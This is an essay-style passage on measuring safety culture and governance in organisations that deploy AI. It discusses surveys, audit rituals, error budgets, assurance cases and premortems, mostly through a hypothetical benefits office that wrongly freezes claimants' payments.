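The title is too strong, because a survey can be a useful predictor even if most accidents happen in squadrons that scored well. Suppose 90 squadrons score well and each has a 1% chance of an accident each year, while ten score badly and each has a 3% chance. Three quarters of accidents would then be expected in the squadrons that scored well. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied to the survey, and the researchers decided which of the investigators' findings matched which survey questions. There was also a hint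 of trouble in the answers, since 32% of respondents chose a description in which crews broke rules for operational advantage as well as for safety.

The case reveals a problem with interpreting surveys. The squadron's members said that managers trusted crews to depart from the rules when safety required it. That answer can be a sign of maturity or a sign that departing from the rules has become routine.

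Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* makes a similar comparison for Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. A 2003 survey had given a much better impression of the platform than investigators did after a gas blowout in 2004. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame the loss of control on a culture that fitted safety-critical work around business performance. But they also describe how about 35 people stayed on the platform, surrounded by gas that could have ignited, and broke several safety regulations to restore power and seal the well. This behaviour would have lowered the platform's score on a survey of rule compliance, even though it saved the platform.

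### Measuring organisations that use AI

None of these studies tested whether a culture score predicts harm from AI. Their results may not carry over, because factory workers know when a colleague falls off a ladder, but staff in the benefits office may never hear from a claimant whose payment they wrongly froze. Those staff could sincerely rate their office highly for safety.

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports an assessment of a multinational with more than 50 business units. It covered nine subjects, including culture, privacy, fairness and accountability. Over about a year, the researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents. They found that the company had a responsible AI charter, but units interpreted it differently and often had no single route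 for escalating a high-risk project. A unit might deal with an incident itself and never tell the others.

These findings are useful to the company, and testing its models would not have produced them. However, the researchers gave no score to compare with later failures and did not examine the systems' code or data. They also covered only AI the company had built itself, so a business that buys its software would need a different assessment. Several of the researchers work for the luxury-goods group LVMH, which may have helped them get access but makes the assessment less independent.

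They also noticed that people became defensive when they thought they were being judged, so they presented the work as a learning exercise, which a regulator can't easily do. If the benefits office could lose its software licence, or its manager a bonus, because of a culture score, staff would soon learn which answers to give. A survey that predicted accidents when nothing depended on the results might then stop predicting them. The readiness method of Legara and colleagues, which also hasn't been tested against later outcomes, would face similar pressure.

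### When assessment becomes a ritual

Social scientists worry more generally that organisations may practise risk management without reducing any risk. Kroll and colleagues draw on three of them, including Michael Power, who studied the spread of auditing and warned of "expensive but meaningless rituals" that become an end in themselves. Another, Lauren Edelman, studied how employers respond to laws on discrimination and harassment. She found that they can create the visible structures the law seems to require, such as a policy and a complaints office, without much changing working life. This *symbolic compliance* need not be cynical, since the people who write the policy may believe in it.

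Susan Silbey objects to the idea that managers can install a safety culture. In her account, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and it affects which actions people regard as possible. Posters telling caseworkers to speak up, for example, will change very little in a benefits office where everyone remembers that the last person who did was punished.

Norway's rail administration put considerable effort into improvements after the 2010 assessment. When Rolfsen's team returned in 2011, they concluded that this work suffered from the same organisational weaknesses it was meant to fix, and the administration needed to get better at managing change before the improvements could work.

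Documentation can easily become a ritual. Kroll and colleagues write that datasheets and model cards can help people discuss risks, but only if staff use them when they make design choices, approve a launch or investigate a failure. They say researchers still need to study the documents in use to find out whether they reduce risk. Experiments by Rao and colleagues offer some early evidence, since people reasoned more carefully with redesigned risk reports, but no participant was deciding about a real deployment. Large amounts of irrelevant paperwork could make matters worse by hiding important information.

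An assessor could test whether a document is only a ritual by asking the organisation to name the last decision that changed because of it. An office that had delayed a launch or rewritten its freeze rule after reading a model card could answer at once, but the municipality that recorded "Yes" for Avola's impact assessments might have struggled.

Rituals also tend to form around whatever is easy to count. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that advocates had asked why New York's audits of hiring tools cover race, ethnicity and sex but not disability, and were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued at the same workshop that a little information about a potentially serious risk is far better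 than none.

The best reply to critics of audit is that even a purely ritual audit leaves a record, which a whistleblower or an ombudsman can use. If an office files a false statement that all its reviewers have enough time, for example, somebody can at least check it.

### Error budgets

An organisation is less likely to explain away bad news if it has agreed in advance how to respond. The best-developed example in software is *site reliability engineering*, the discipline of keeping large online services running, which took shape at Google. Its practitioners set a target for how much of the time a service must work and treat the remainder as an *error budget*.

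With a target of 99.9% over 30 days, the arithmetic is:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes

43,200 × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes of permitted failure

Suppose a faulty update takes the service down for 30 minutes on the fourth day, leaving the team 13.2 minutes of allowed downtime. A second failure of 15 minutes would use that up, and the team would then stop launching new features until the service was back within its target. Managers accepted this rule before they knew which launch it would delay, so nobody has to argue about whether a particular launch is too risky.

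Google's engineers write that the budget removes the politics from such disputes. Kroll and colleagues think it moves the politics earlier, to when managers agree on the target. Senior managers can usually still override the rule, but doing so is deliberately awkward and leads to a written review.

The benefits office could try the same thing with wrong decisions. Say it handles 40,000 claims in a month of 20 working days and accepts wrongful freezes in at most 0.1% of them, which gives a budget of 40. The staffing arrangements discussed earlier would use it up very quickly:

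| Arrangement | Wrongful freezes a day | When the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers who catch 39% of wrong flags, with unread flags taking effect | 61 | First day |
| Five reviewers who catch 39% | 44 | First day |
| Two reviewers who catch 39%, with no freeze until one of them confirms the flag | 18 | Third day |
| Five reviewers who catch every wrong flag | 0 | Never |

The office would also have to decide what happens next. It might pay every claimant until a panel found out what was going wrong, and accept that some of the money would go to fraudulent claims.

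Wrongful freezes are harder to measure than website outages. Monitoring software can time an outage, but a wrongful freeze looks like a correct one until somebody examines the file. If the office froze 1,000 payments in a month, and a panel re-examined 100 of them and found four mistakes, the true total could plausibly be between 11 and 99, so the office wouldn't know whether it had kept to its budget of 40. Counting successful appeals would be easier, but then the office could stay within budget by rejecting appeals or by making the appeal form harder to find.

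A single number also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An outage usually delays many users by a few minutes each, while a wrongful freeze can leave one family unable to pay its rent. Under a budget of 40 freezes, a two-day freeze counts the same as a three-month freeze. Counting days without income would correct that, but then one claimant's 90 days would count the same as two days each for 45 people. The office would probably need a limit on the total number of days and a separate limit on how long any one person can go without money.

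Some people will object to budgeting for such harm at all. Site reliability engineers accept what Kroll and colleagues call "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineers try to avoid losses entirely. But an office that makes decisions about thousands of people would exceed a budget of zero every month, and staff would come to ignore it. A workable compromise might be to budget for short delays that the office fully repays, and to treat any long wrongful freeze as an incident that somebody must investigate.

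An online company loses money and customers when its service is down, so it has its own reasons to keep to an error budget. A benefits office has less reason to, because a wrongful freeze mostly harms the claimant, who can't go to another office. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with an organisation's own interests, the commitment to safety has to come from regulators or others outside it. For a benefits office, a court, a city council or an ombudsman would probably have to set the error budget and enforce it.

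### Assurance cases, premortems and appointed critics

An *assurance case* sets out specific claims about a system, the evidence for each claim, and who is responsible for making, challenging and revising it. A safety case is one version. Part of an assurance case for the benefits office might read:

| Claim | Evidence | A critic's question |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody freezes a payment before a reviewer has read the file | Times recorded by the payment system | How long did the reviewer have the file open? |
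| Reviewers catch at least 80% of wrong flags | Results from test files with planted errors | Were the planted errors as hard to spot as real ones? |
| The office lifts a wrongful freeze within two days | Appeal records | What happened to claimants who never appealed? |

Much of an assurance case's value comes from the critic's column, because a team that wants to launch will naturally collect evidence in favour of launching. Kroll and colleagues cite one study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as the critic.

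The idea for the test files in the second row comes from *chaos engineering*, in which engineers deliberately cause failures in a running service to see whether it recovers. The office could add invented claims with known errors to the reviewers' queue, ensuring that no real payment depended on them. This would measure the catch rate directly and continuously, and would be harder to fake than a survey answer. Reviewers might resent being tested in secret, so it would help if managers announced the practice and reported results for the team rather than for each person.

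In a *premortem*, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons. Before launch, the office's staff might imagine a newspaper report next June about hundreds of families who could not pay their rent. One caseworker might write that the appeals desk had only one employee in August. She may have known this all along but not wanted to seem negative. A premortem makes raising such problems part of her job, but it doesn't oblige the office to fix them by, for example, hiring a second person for the desk.

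Some organisations appoint a permanent critic or ask someone to play devil's advocate in meetings. Experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) suggest assigned dissent is a poor substitute for real disagreement. Kroll and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that dissent has limited effects when it is not sincere or when the rest of the group sees it as a procedural exercise. People can discount an argument more easily when they know its author was told to make it. These experiments studied group discussion, so they don't show how a critic with years of experience and a real veto would fare.

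Besides sincerity, a critic needs independence, access to the relevant information, protection from retaliation, and some power over the decision. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger in the cold were sincere, but they could not stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues add that it matters whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive, so that staff don't have to win the same argument each time.

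In the benefits office, any reviewer might have the power to suspend freezes for a day, and only the director could overrule her, with written reasons. If nobody used the power for a year, the office would need to find out whether reviewers had seen nothing wrong or had been afraid to use it.
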